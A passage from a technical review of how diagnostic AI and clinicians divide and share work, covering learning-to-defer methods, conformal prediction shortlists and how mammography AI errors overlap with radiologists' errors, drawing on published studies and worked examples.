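The team's test on chest X-rays remains more useful. It used records of 23,954 people in Bangladesh, and the task was to decide who needed a sputum test for tuberculosis. CoDoC raised the specificity of three commercial AIs but did not improve the two most accurate ones. Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether any rule based on the score could have helped those two. They let CoDoC choose up to ten separate score ranges for passing cases to radiologists, and they trained it on the same cases they used to test it. Even with this unfair advantage,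 the gain was close to zero. A service can run the same check on its own records before it designs a split.

Much of the research on learning to defer has used simulated experts. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 possible findings. They describe this as the first test on real medical images with human readings, although CoDoC and the retinal study had already used real readings for closely related methods. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. A system that learned to choose between the AI and unaided radiologists reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. When the system could also choose to show radiologists the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38.2% of cases went to radiologists.

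That is a striking gain from a small dataset. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled them into one imaginary reader. One version of the system also reached 97.5% when its only input was which finding was in question, without the image or the AI's output. The gain may therefore come from learning which findings to leave to guided radiologists rather than from recognising difficult images. On two larger datasets, the simpler choice beat both the AI and the radiologists, but the team had simulated the AI's answers and the guided readings.

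### Measuring how people respond to the AI's probability

A much larger experiment, on a different task, found almost no benefit from showing people the AI's output once the AI had taken the right cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky look for the best division of cases between people and the AI without modelling how people think. They estimate one curve, V(x), the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. To maximize the share of correct decisions, the AI should take every case where that larger probability exceeds V(x).

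The curve is what economists call a sufficient statistic, meaning that a designer who has it needs no other information about people's knowledge, effort or biases to make the choice. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the AI presents it or which cases the AI has removed.

In July 2024, 1,501 members of the public each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false, with a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each one. The researchers had calibrated the AI by sorting its raw scores into 200 groups. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they had or could look up information that the AI lacked. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy it. Participants and the AI were equally accurate at probabilities of 33% and 69%, so the AI should decide alone below 33%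 and above 69%, and people should decide in between.

In September 2024, the researchers tested five designs on about 2,000 new participants, having predicted the accuracy of each from the first stage.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
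| People decide everything and see one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI takes the confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI takes the confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Showing people its probability raised accuracy by 3.5 points when they decided every case, but by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, when the AI had already decided the cases it was confident about. This is because the AI is unsure about the remaining cases, and people learn little from a probability near one half. Combining people's own probability estimates with the AI's in the best possible way would have reached 75.3%, so a more elaborate design could have added little.

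Participants relied too little on the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Correcting that overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. An earlier experiment by Agarwal and others found the reverse among radiologists. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%, although this only modestly reduced what they found out.

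Because V(x) describes people, the researchers could put a newer AI into the same calculation without another experiment. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time. The best design would still give people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. It would be only 0.4 points more accurate than full automation, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. If people saw the AI's probability and decided on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The AI's real lead may be larger, because 12 of the 20 apparent AI errors the team checked had wrong or ambiguous labels.

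A diagnostic service could adopt the method more safely than the numbers, which come from participants who were not experts, judging statements of which about 65% were true, with both kinds of error counted equally. A screening service would need to know V(x) for x near 1 in 2,000, where even tens of thousands of readings contain few cancers. The assumption behind the curve also held less well when people worked without AI. They beat the prediction by 1.6 points, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them. Radiologists and an AI reading the same image may find even more of the same cases difficult.

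Agarwal and colleagues tested their designs on new participants, while Sun and colleagues recombined existing readings. Until someone runs a test like Agarwal's with radiologists, it seems sensible to decide first which cases the AI handles alone, and to show experts its output on the rest only if there is evidence that this helps.

### Few labels, limited time and different patients

All of these methods except the reject rule need evidence of how experts perform, and a new service may have little. Smoothing can partly make up for this. Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC, which uses smoothing, beat a plain search for the best threshold when it had fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from, but the two performed almost equally on large datasets. They also report that CoDoC outperformed both the AI and the clinicians after being tuned on only 40 cases from a new hospital.

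Other researchers have tried to learn about an individual expert from a few examples. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes two such methods, EA-L2D and L2D-Pop, which use a small set of an expert's past decisions to decide when to pass that person a case. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the same problem. Small sets may be enough for common findings, but at a prevalence of 0.7%, a set of 50 mammograms includes a cancer only about a third of the time, so it shows almost nothing about which cancers a radiologist misses. Pooling data from several experts is often good enough. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader it had not learned from, and Agarwal and colleagues calculated that tailoring their design to individuals would add little.

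When experts' time is limited, a reading can be worth more than it costs. If the invented service refers more mammograms than its radiologists can read, it has to raise the cut-off, starting by closing the cases where a reading would do the least good. If the cut-off ends up at 1 in 1,000, the last reading given up would have prevented 40 of expected harm and caused 10 in false recalls. An extra reading is then worth 30, although it costs 10, so the service should be willing to pay up to 30 for one done in overtime. DeCCaF, a 2024 method that *No Need for Learning to Defer?* also describes, accounts for both capacity limits and unequal error costs when allocating cases. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) continues this work.

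Capacity and error are also connected, because a tired radiologist may find fewer cancers. If so, a fixed d overstates the value of the last readings in a long shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) addresses fatigue, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes over time.

When patients differ from those in the AI's training data, both the AI's accuracy and the meaning of its scores can change. Dvijotham and colleagues tested the AI behind their British results at an American screening centre, where it performed worse. After retuning on 8,783 local examinations, CoDoC raised specificity by 3.2 percentage points over the centre's single readers without lowering sensitivity, and needed 55% fewer readings. This shows that a service can adapt a threshold with local data, but not that it can use another service's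 threshold unchanged.

Retuning also has limits within a single population. Among British women over 70, the AI's specificity was well below the radiologists'. Although CoDoC had no age data, it recovered much of the loss by passing more of these women's mammograms to radiologists. It still did no better for this group than the radiologists alone.

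## Having the AI shorten the list of possible findings

When an AI shortlists possible findings instead of closing cases itself, an expert still decides every case but has fewer answers to consider. This suits tasks with many possible answers, such as naming a skin condition, better than it suits screening, where the first decision is only between "normal" and "recall". In Li and colleagues' economic model, experts need less time when the AI leaves less uncertainty.

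The simplest shortlist has a fixed length, such as the five conditions with the highest AI scores. Five is too many for an obvious wart and may be too few for an unusual rash. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, varies the length from case to case and lets the service choose in advance how often the list may omit the right answer.

### Building the list

Suppose an AI divides its probability among forty skin conditions, and the service has 1,000 past cases with known diagnoses that the AI did not see in training. These are the calibration cases. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, use the standard procedure:

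1. For each calibration case, subtract the AI's probability for the correct diagnosis from 1. A high score means that the AI gave the correct diagnosis little chance.
2. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. For 95% coverage, its position is 0.95 × 1,001, rounded up, which is the 951st smallest score.
3. For a new patient, calculate the same score for each of the forty conditions and list every condition whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

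If the 951st score is 0.92, the list includes every condition to which the AI gives a probability of at least 8%. A patient with a 97% probability of a wart gets a list of one. A patient with probabilities of 45% for eczema, 30% for psoriasis, 12% for a fungal infection and at most 6% for anything else gets a list of three.

Coverage is the share of lists that contain the correct diagnosis. If a new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the score of their correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The diagnosis makes the list in 951 of those places, so coverage is 95%. A less accurate AI has a higher cut-off and therefore longer lists, but they contain the correct diagnosis just as often.

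### What 95% coverage leaves open

The 95% guarantee in conformal prediction is an average over all patients, and the list for a particular patient may be much more or much less reliable. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) goes beyond this guarantee when it interprets an example list containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that this patient has one of the two.

Rare conditions can do badly under such an average. If the lists contain the right answer for only half of a rare 2% of cases, they need 95.9% coverage of the other 98% to reach 95% overall:

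0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 95.9% = 95%

Of 100,000 patients, 5,000 would get a list without the right answer, including 1,000 of the 2,000 who have rare conditions.

A service could calculate a separate cut-off for a rare condition, but a condition that makes up 2% of cases supplies only about 20 of the 1,000 calibration cases. The cut-off for 95% coverage is then the highest of the 20 scores, and the true coverage could plausibly be between 83% and almost 100%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee, which holds for any number of calibration cases, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few. The guarantee holds for small numbers only because it averages over all the sets of calibration cases a service might have drawn, and a real service has one set. A service aiming for 95% coverage will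 usually get between 93.6% and 96.3% with 1,000 calibration cases, and between 90% and 98% with 100.

Coverage also counts an omitted melanoma and an omitted wart as the same error. In the example above, the list leaves out melanoma even though the AI gives it a probability of 6%. The invented screening service, by contrast, sent mammograms to radiologists unless the risk of cancer was below about 1 in 4,000. A simple remedy is to keep melanoma on every list, or to give it a much lower probability cut-off than harmless conditions. This makes the lists slightly longer and can only raise coverage.

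### Whether the expert must choose from the list

With a strict shortlist, the expert has to choose one of the listed answers. With an advisory shortlist, the expert may choose something else. The accuracy of each is:

Strict: c × a

Advisory: c × b + (1 − c) × r

Here c is the coverage, a and b are the shares of cases that experts get right when the right answer is on the list, and r is the share they get right when it is missing. Experts who must choose from the list can never be more accurate than its coverage. But with 95% coverage, letting them leave the list adds only 2.5 percentage points if they find half of the missing answers. They lose more than that if this freedom also leads them to reject lists that contain the right answer, and their accuracy on the other 95% of cases falls by 2.7 points as a result.

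Straitouri and colleagues proposed the strict version because it does not require experts to know when to trust the AI. They compare it to aircraft systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions, and add that experts should still be able to switch off the restriction in extreme circumstances. On a set of small photographs, people alone were right 94.7% of the time and one AI was right 92.8% of the time. With strict lists from that AI, simulated experts reached 98.7%, compared with 96.7% for the best fixed-length list. No person actually used the lists, and the team predicted the choices from the mistakes people had made unaided.

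In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) then tested both versions on 2,751 members of the public, who made 194,407 choices about 1,200 distorted photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a dog or a truck. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI alone 84.8%. The advisory list ended with an "Other" option that let participants pick any other label. Participants were more accurate with strict lists at every coverage level where the lists were competitive.

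The researchers explain this by noting that participants with advisory lists seldom found the right answer when it was missing from the list, and more often chose wrongly when it was there. This comparison is suggestive but incomplete, because people also choose wrongly from strict lists. Total accuracy is better evidence, and it favours the strict version for this task.

A strict list can also make an expert wrong who would have been right alone. If experts are right in 76% of cases and the lists omit the right answer in 5%, this happens in 3.8% of all cases, provided that the omissions are unrelated to the experts' own errors. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep this harm below a limit that the designer sets. It needs only a record of people's unaided answers and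 an assumption about their behaviour that the researchers call natural but unverifiable. Using data from two human experiments, they found that lists that caused less of this harm were also less accurate overall. A hospital might accept lower accuracy to reduce this harm, since a patient has a particular grievance if the software prevented a right diagnosis that the doctor would have made alone.

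Requiring people to choose from options selected by an AI has also worked in a task with many steps. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire, in which an AI limited the burning squares they could choose at each turn. With the best limit, players scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI playing alone. The gain over the AI is more impressive because the AI alone was already much better than the people. But a wrong diagnosis is harder to make up for than a bad turn in the game, which a player can partly make up for at the next turn.

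### Long lists and missing answers

Varying the length of the list seems to help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 450 participants and advisory lists. A third of the participants did each of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. Within each task, participants had no AI, a list of three labels or a conformal list. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list so that any difference in results between them came from their length.

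People were more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of three labels on all three tasks. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with lists of three. The conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and people gained most when the list had a single label. People did not work consistently faster with conformal lists.

The AI's first choice would have been right for 67.2% of the comments, 8 percentage points more than people achieved with its conformal lists. It was also more accurate than people with those lists at classifying names. People with lists tended to do worse than people without AI on the objects that the AI recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

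Lists become much longer when there are more possible answers. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to choose one of 1,000 labels for each photograph. Participants were right 41% of the time without AI, 63% with the AI's first choice, 64% with its ten most likely labels and 66% with a conformal list. They could always search for a label the AI had not suggested.

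For difficult but undistorted photographs, participants with conformal lists were right 74% of the time when the lists averaged 8 labels and 53% when they averaged 51.5. The photographs with longer lists were probably harder too, so length may explain only part of the drop. But participants with conformal lists did overlook right answers, since the right label was on the list in 60% of their errors on undistorted photographs.

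The researchers also blurred some photographs or added artificial snow or frost, which made the AI much less accurate. The results for the difficult ones show what can happen when the right answer is missing:

| What participants saw | Right answer shown, shorter lists | Participants correct, shorter lists | Right answer shown, longer lists | Participants correct, longer lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
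| No AI | None | 23.6% | None | 52.2% |
| AI's first choice | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Ten most likely labels | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal list | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

"Shorter" and "longer" refer to photographs whose conformal lists averaged 30 and 91 labels. For the photographs with longer lists, the ten most likely labels usually did not include the right one, and participants who saw them did far worse than those who had no AI, even though they were free to ignore the suggestions. The conformal lists contained the right answer for nine photographs in ten, but with about 91 labels to look through, participants did no better than without AI.

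The conformal guarantee did not apply to the distorted photographs, because the calibration cases were undistorted. The 90% coverage was partly due to a lucky choice of images, and the researchers found that about 80% was more typical. The guarantee could also stop applying when a clinic buys a new camera. The list will always omit any skin condition outside the 40 that the AI knows.

These results make it hard to recommend one coverage level. Raising it adds answers that experts may not read carefully, and lowering it leaves the correct diagnosis off the list more often. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) advises against drawing general conclusions about the best level from a single experiment.

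### When the most accurate list is unsafe

A service might try to avoid the problem by choosing whichever list makes its experts most accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which that list leaves out the most likely condition. A patient has condition A with probability 40%, B with 35% and C with 25%. The expert never confuses B with C, but mistakes each of them for A 40% of the time, and can only guess when the condition is A. With all three on the list, the expert is right 49% of the time. If the list leaves out A, the expert correctly diagnoses every patient with B or C, and accuracy rises to 60%.

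The most accurate strict list therefore omits A, the most likely condition, and the expert misdiagnoses everyone who has it. If A is a cancer, no clinic should use that list. Conformal prediction cannot produce that list, because it adds conditions from most to least probable according to the AI.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the most accurate list is computationally intractable in general. However, their shortcut, which repeatedly adds the most useful remaining answer, almost always found that list in their tests. On the most distorted photographs they used, simulated experts were 87.4% accurate with the shortcut's lists, compared with 86.0% with the best conformal lists. The simulated experts behaved exactly as the method assumed, so real ones would probably gain less.

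The participants in the human experiments were not doctors making diagnoses. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study by Levy and others in which medical experts labelled concepts in clinical notes. It concluded that suggesting several options may improve accuracy more than suggesting one. This supports giving experts a shortlist, but not requiring them to choose from it. Doctors may also be able to find a diagnosis missing from the list by using a patient's history or an examination, while people classifying a distorted photograph have only the image to work from.

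For diagnosis, an advisory list that always includes the dangerous conditions seems safer than a strict list, although the most direct comparison favoured strict lists. A strict list with one item leaves the expert nothing to decide, so the AI has in effect closed the case. This could happen often, since Zhang and colleagues made conformal lists for 25,000 undistorted photographs and 13,967 of the lists had at most one label. A service that wants to use strict lists should therefore test the single-item ones as carefully as it would test an AI that closes cases.

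### Showing less of the AI's score

A shortlist can also hide information by showing which answers passed the cut-off but not how likely each one is. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether hiding part of a score can improve decisions. They asked 150 loan specialists to approve the loans they expected borrowers to repay, and paid a bonus for each correct decision. Some specialists had no AI, some saw its full score, and others saw only whether the score was above 30%, 50% or 70%.

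Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were the most accurate, by 4 percentage points over those who saw the full score and 6 points over those who had no AI. This may be because people respond badly to scores near the threshold. For example, a specialist may refuse a loan with a score of 55% that they ought to approve. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the specialist cannot tell this loan from one with a score of 90%, and is more likely to approve both.

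The threshold mattered because it was the point at which someone relying on the AI alone should switch from refusing to approving, given that both errors were equally bad. In screening, where missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary reading, that point would be far below 50%.

The study also favoured simple signals under conditions that may not hold in diagnosis. The specialists could learn nothing useful from the applications that the AI's score did not already reflect, so they could do no better than follow the AI. A radiologist who knows that a woman has a lump has more reason to overrule a "normal" result if the score is just below the threshold than if it is close to zero, but a yes-or-no signal hides the difference. However, in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where people did have information beyond the AI's score, replacing the full probability with one of three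 signals made almost no difference. The case for hiding the score is therefore strongest where experts know little that the AI does not, but a service also needs their decision least in those cases.

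## Calculating how an AI's errors carry through to the final result

An AI's error can end a case, as when the AI clears a mammogram that shows cancer and no expert reads it. An error can also mislead the expert who decides next. If it is recorded as a correct answer, an AI retrained on those records can learn to repeat it. It is easiest to calculate the effect of errors that end a case.

### Multiplying the two sensitivities

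When an AI closes cases, a woman's cancer leads to a recall only if the AI refers her case and the expert then detects the cancer. This means that

Sensitivity of the two steps = share of cancers the AI refers × expert's sensitivity on referred cancers

In the invented population, 700 of the 100,000 mammograms show a cancer and the AI closes 60,000 cases. At a sensitivity of exactly 97%, it closes 21 of the cancers (the earlier examples rounded this to 20) and refers 679. Suppose a single radiologist with 80% sensitivity reads the referred cases. This radiologist would find 560 of the 700 cancers without AI, but finds 543 of the 679 referred by the AI, so the service finds 17 fewer.

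To still find 560 cancers, the radiologist would need a sensitivity of 82.5% on the referred cases. The radiologist may reach this without reading any better, because the 80% is an average over all 700 cancers. If the 21 cancers in the closed cases are harder to see than most, the radiologist's average on the other 679 is already above 80%.

The service loses a closed cancer only if the radiologist would have found it, which gives a second formula:

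Sensitivity of the two steps = expert's sensitivity on all cancers − (share of cancers the AI closes × share of those the expert would have found)

If the radiologist would have found 5 of the 21, the service finds 555 cancers, and its sensitivity is 80% − (3% × 5/21), or 79.3%.

| Closed cancers the radiologist would have found | Cancers found in total | Radiologist's sensitivity on referred cancers |
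|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 539 | 79.4% |
| 17 (80% of them) | 543 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 555 | 81.7% |
| None | 560 | 82.5% |

All four rows assume that the radiologist reads the referred cases as carefully as before, which may not be true.

### Why an AI and a radiologist miss the same cancers

The second row of the table assumes independent errors, meaning that a radiologist is as likely to find a cancer the AI closed as any other. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes this assumption as tenable only for tests based on different biology, such as examining tissue by eye and testing for genetic material. For other pairs, it adds a covariance term to the product of the two sensitivities. In the example with 555 cancers, the product is 77.6% and the covariance adds 1.7 percentage points.

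An AI and a radiologist who judge the same image have no such difference in biology. Their errors can coincide even if neither influences the other, because some cancers are hard for both to detect. Suppose 600 of the 700 cancers are easy and 100 are hard. The AI refers all the easy ones and 79 of the hard ones, and the radiologist finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Without AI, the radiologist would still find 560 cancers, including only about 4 of the 21 that the AI closes without referral.

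Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment on 27 independently written versions of a program. Across a million tests of each version, they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

### How much the errors overlap in practice

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran an AI on Norwegian mammograms that two radiologists had already read. The women had 7,789 cancers, of which radiologists had found 5,977 at screening and 1,812 were interval cancers. The share of closed cancers that radiologists had found depends heavily on how many examinations the AI closes:

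| Examinations closed | Cancers closed | Cancers among these that radiologists had found | Number expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 363 | 21 (6%) | 279 |
| 70% | 732 | 107 (15%) | 562 |
| 80% | 1,038 | 200 (19%) | 797 |
| 90% | 1,539 | 423 (27%) | 1,181 |

At 70%, the sensitivity of screening would fall by 1.4 percentage points, from 76.7% to 75.3%. Multiplying the two sensitivities predicts a fall of 7.2 points.

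The overlap weakens as the AI closes more. Raising the share it closes from 80% to 90% would close another 501 cancers, of which radiologists had found 223 (45%). A service therefore cannot assume that the overlap measured at a cautious threshold holds at a higher one.

The invented loss of 5 in 560, or 0.9%, is realistic for an AI that closes 60% of cases. In Hovda and colleagues' data, the AI would miss 0.4% of the cancers radiologists had found if it closed half the examinations, and 1.8% if it closed 70%. Two other Norwegian samples show larger losses when an AI removes about 70% of the reading: 2.7% in the tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography) study that Yao and Chae discuss, and 3.1% in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*.

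Any measure of overlap also depends on which cancers it includes. Many interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram, and counting them as shared misses makes the overlap look stronger. Excluding interval cancers would eliminate the overlap in the Norwegian data, because radiologists had found all the other cancers. The count of 107 lost cancers would not change, so it is a better guide for a service than any correlation.

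Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, left out interval cancers when they simulated a German service. Their AI closed about 63% of examinations from two outside screening sites, at a threshold meant to refer 97% of cancers. Lowering this target to 95% reduced the sensitivity of a single radiologist working with the AI by 1.5 points. This is close to the 1.7 points expected if the AI's and the radiologist's errors were independent and the AI closed exactly 2% more of the cancers. Taken alone, this figure would suggest that their errors barely overlap.

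The AI misses some cancers that radiologists find suspicious. Of the 107 cancers that the Norwegian AI would have closed at 70%, both radiologists had rated 12 at least 3 out of 5 for suspicion. Hovda and colleagues think the AI should most likely have scored these higher.

An AI and a radiologist with equal sensitivity can find different cancers. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, set an AI's threshold so that the AI found the same share of 2,033 Danish cancers as the first reader, about 63.5%. The AI and the first reader disagreed on 23% of the cancers. Each therefore found about 11.5% that the other missed, and both missed the same 25% or so, compared with 13% if their errors were independent.

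Those figures probably favour the radiologists, because women flagged only by the AI had no further tests. When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screen or up to seven years later, the AI had flagged 35.9% of all the cancers and the first reader 31.5%. Some of the later cancers may not have existed when the women had their mammograms.

The AI and radiologists may also miss different kinds of cancer. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that the cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those human readers missed. But they had only 26 cancers, and they counted a cancer as missed by human readers if a single reader missed it and the AI did not.

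### When overlap helps and when it hurts

If the AI closes cases on its own, missing a cancer that the radiologist would also have missed does not add to the cancers missed under existing practice, although the woman still has an undetected cancer. A second reader or safety net is meant to find cancers the radiologist misses, so an AI in either role fails at its purpose when it misses the same ones.

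Amoei and colleagues propose a test for the second situation, intended for language models that check clinicians' diagnoses. A hospital records the clinician's unaided answer and the AI's answer on the same cases, then counts how often both are wrong. In their example, the clinician errs on 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the AI on 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.71%. The hospital finds that both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice the expected rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if the observed rate exceeds a set limit, such as 1.2 times the expected rate.

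A service following that rule would reject the Norwegian AI. At the 70% threshold, the AI and the radiologists missed the same 625 cancers, 3.7 times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. But because of this overlap, closing 70% of examinations would miss few of the cancers that radiologists find. The rule suits a service that wants a second opinion from the AI, but not one that wants the AI to close cases.

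The audit must also be large. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at the error rates in their example, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

In the mathematical model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), when a person's evidence overlaps more with the AI's, the AI must be more capable before its advice helps, but a less capable AI can outperform the pair by deciding alone. A service whose radiologists and AI rely on the same image features therefore has less to gain from having them decide together.

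### Where the former false alarms fall

Closing cases can also prevent false recalls. Suppose the single radiologist used to recall 3% of the 99,300 healthy women, or 2,979. The AI closes 59,979 of the 99,300 cases and refers the other 39,321. How many false recalls remain depends on how many of the 2,979 women had low AI scores.

| Former false recalls among closed cases | False recalls that remain | Rate among referred healthy women |
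|---|---|---|
| 60%, the same share as all healthy women | 1,180 | 3.0% |
| 17% | 2,460 | 6.3% |
| None | 2,979 | 7.6% |

A rate below 3% is possible, but only if radiologists falsely recalled women with low AI scores more often than other healthy women.

The 17% comes from PRAIM. In the control group, where radiologists read without the AI-supported software, Eisemann and colleagues report 7,727 recalls and 1,202 cancers, which leaves 6,525 false recalls. The AI had classed 53.3% of the examinations as normal. These included 1,162 recalls and 25 cancers, and therefore 1,137 false recalls, or 17% of the total. The control group was not a random sample, because some radiologists chose the AI-supported software mainly for examinations already tagged normal. Still, the figures suggest that when radiologists recall someone unnecessarily, the AI often hasn't classed the examination as normal either.

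A service that assumed an even spread would expect to prevent 60% of its false recalls but might prevent only 17%. It might also misjudge its radiologist. In the middle row, the radiologist's false recall rate among the healthy women whose mammograms they read rises from 3% to 6.3%, even though they make the same decision on each mammogram as before.

Recalls can rise even when an AI closes cases. In the Spanish trial of AI triage, the AI strategy led to 14.8% more recalls than standard double reading, according to cancer.fr. Closing a case cannot add a recall, so the increase must have come from the referred cases, which radiologists read with AI support.

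### Adding a safety net

A safety net can make up for some of the cancers that the split loses:

Cancers gained = referred cancers the expert missed × share with an alert × share of those alerts that lead to a recall

In the example with 555 detected cancers, the AI refers 679 cancers and the radiologist misses 124 of them. If the AI alerts the radiologist to 30 of the missed cancers and 20 of those alerts lead to a recall, the total detected rises to 575, compared with 560 without AI. The additional cancers are found in other women, so the alerts do not help the 5 women with detectable cancers whose cases the AI closed.

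The same AI is also unlikely to catch the examinations it has wrongly closed. Even if the safety net had covered the 10% of examinations with the highest scores, it would have included none of the 107 cancers in the Norwegian data of Hovda and colleagues. A service would need a different AI or a person to catch these errors.

Every stage of a safety net loses some alerts. In PRAIM, the AI's score was high enough for an alert on 3,959 examinations, but the alert appeared only on the 2,233 that a radiologist using the software had marked "normal". Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls. Of the women recalled, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the number of cancers among those examinations will be known only after follow-up.

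Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation that radiologists accept every alert. With the triage setting fixed, making the safety net more sensitive raised overall sensitivity from 88.4% to 92.1% and lowered specificity from 95.0% to 92.1%. Radiologists in PRAIM accepted fewer than half of the alerts they saw, so a real service would probably have a smaller gain in sensitivity and fewer false alarms than the simulation.

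An alert may also point to the wrong place. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI marked the right place for 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place for 11. A simulation that counts every high score as a detected cancer would credit the AI with all 27.

### Longer chains

Each additional step that can dismiss a suspected cancer multiplies the overall sensitivity by the share of cancers that step keeps. Four steps that each keep 95% of the cancers reaching them together keep 81%. Each step's share must be estimated from the cases that reach it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* reports that estimates that ignore this are generally biased.

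*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested an AI as a final step that could dismiss cases two radiologists and an arbitrator had decided to recall. At one threshold, the AI would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls but cut sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%, missing about 17 more of the 305 cancers. People who dismiss suspicious cases face a similar trade-off. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators overruled false alarms from the AI, but also its recalls of some women whose cancer was found only later.

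A step that can add a suspicion, such as a safety net, can reduce missed cases but increase false alarms. The order of the steps also matters, because an AI that closes cases before anyone reads them saves reading time, while one that dismisses recalls after the reading saves only further tests.

### Errors that mislead the next decision

So far, the AI has affected only which cases the expert receives. If the expert also sees the AI's output, an error can do harm even when the AI refers the case. Suppose 30 of the referred cancers have scores just above the threshold. The radiologist would have found 12 of them unaided but, reassured by the low scores, finds only 6. The service misses 6 more cancers as a result, which exceeds the 5 it misses because the AI closed the cases. The AI's sensitivity of 97% doesn't reflect these 6 misses because the AI referred all 30 cancers.

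In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI and the human first readers had nearly the same sensitivity, 83.6% and 84.3%. After the second reader's decision, sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a person did. One could not have predicted this gap from the first readers' sensitivity alone, though the sample was small enough that some of it could be due to chance.

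Withholding an AI's doubtful predictions can prevent some errors but cause others. In an experiment reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions lowered their accuracy, and withholding those predictions restored some of it. But withholding also led at least the clinicians who had not used AI in practice to miss more patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as reassurance.

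The clinician's answer can also mislead the AI. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a language model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Errors that were independent in testing can therefore become shared once one party sees the other's answer.

### Errors that return through retraining

If the service retrains its AI on its own records, the 60,000 closed cases may enter the training data as normal mammograms. Only 21 of those labels are wrong, but they all belong to cancers the AI already scored too low. The next version may learn to score similar cancers even lower.

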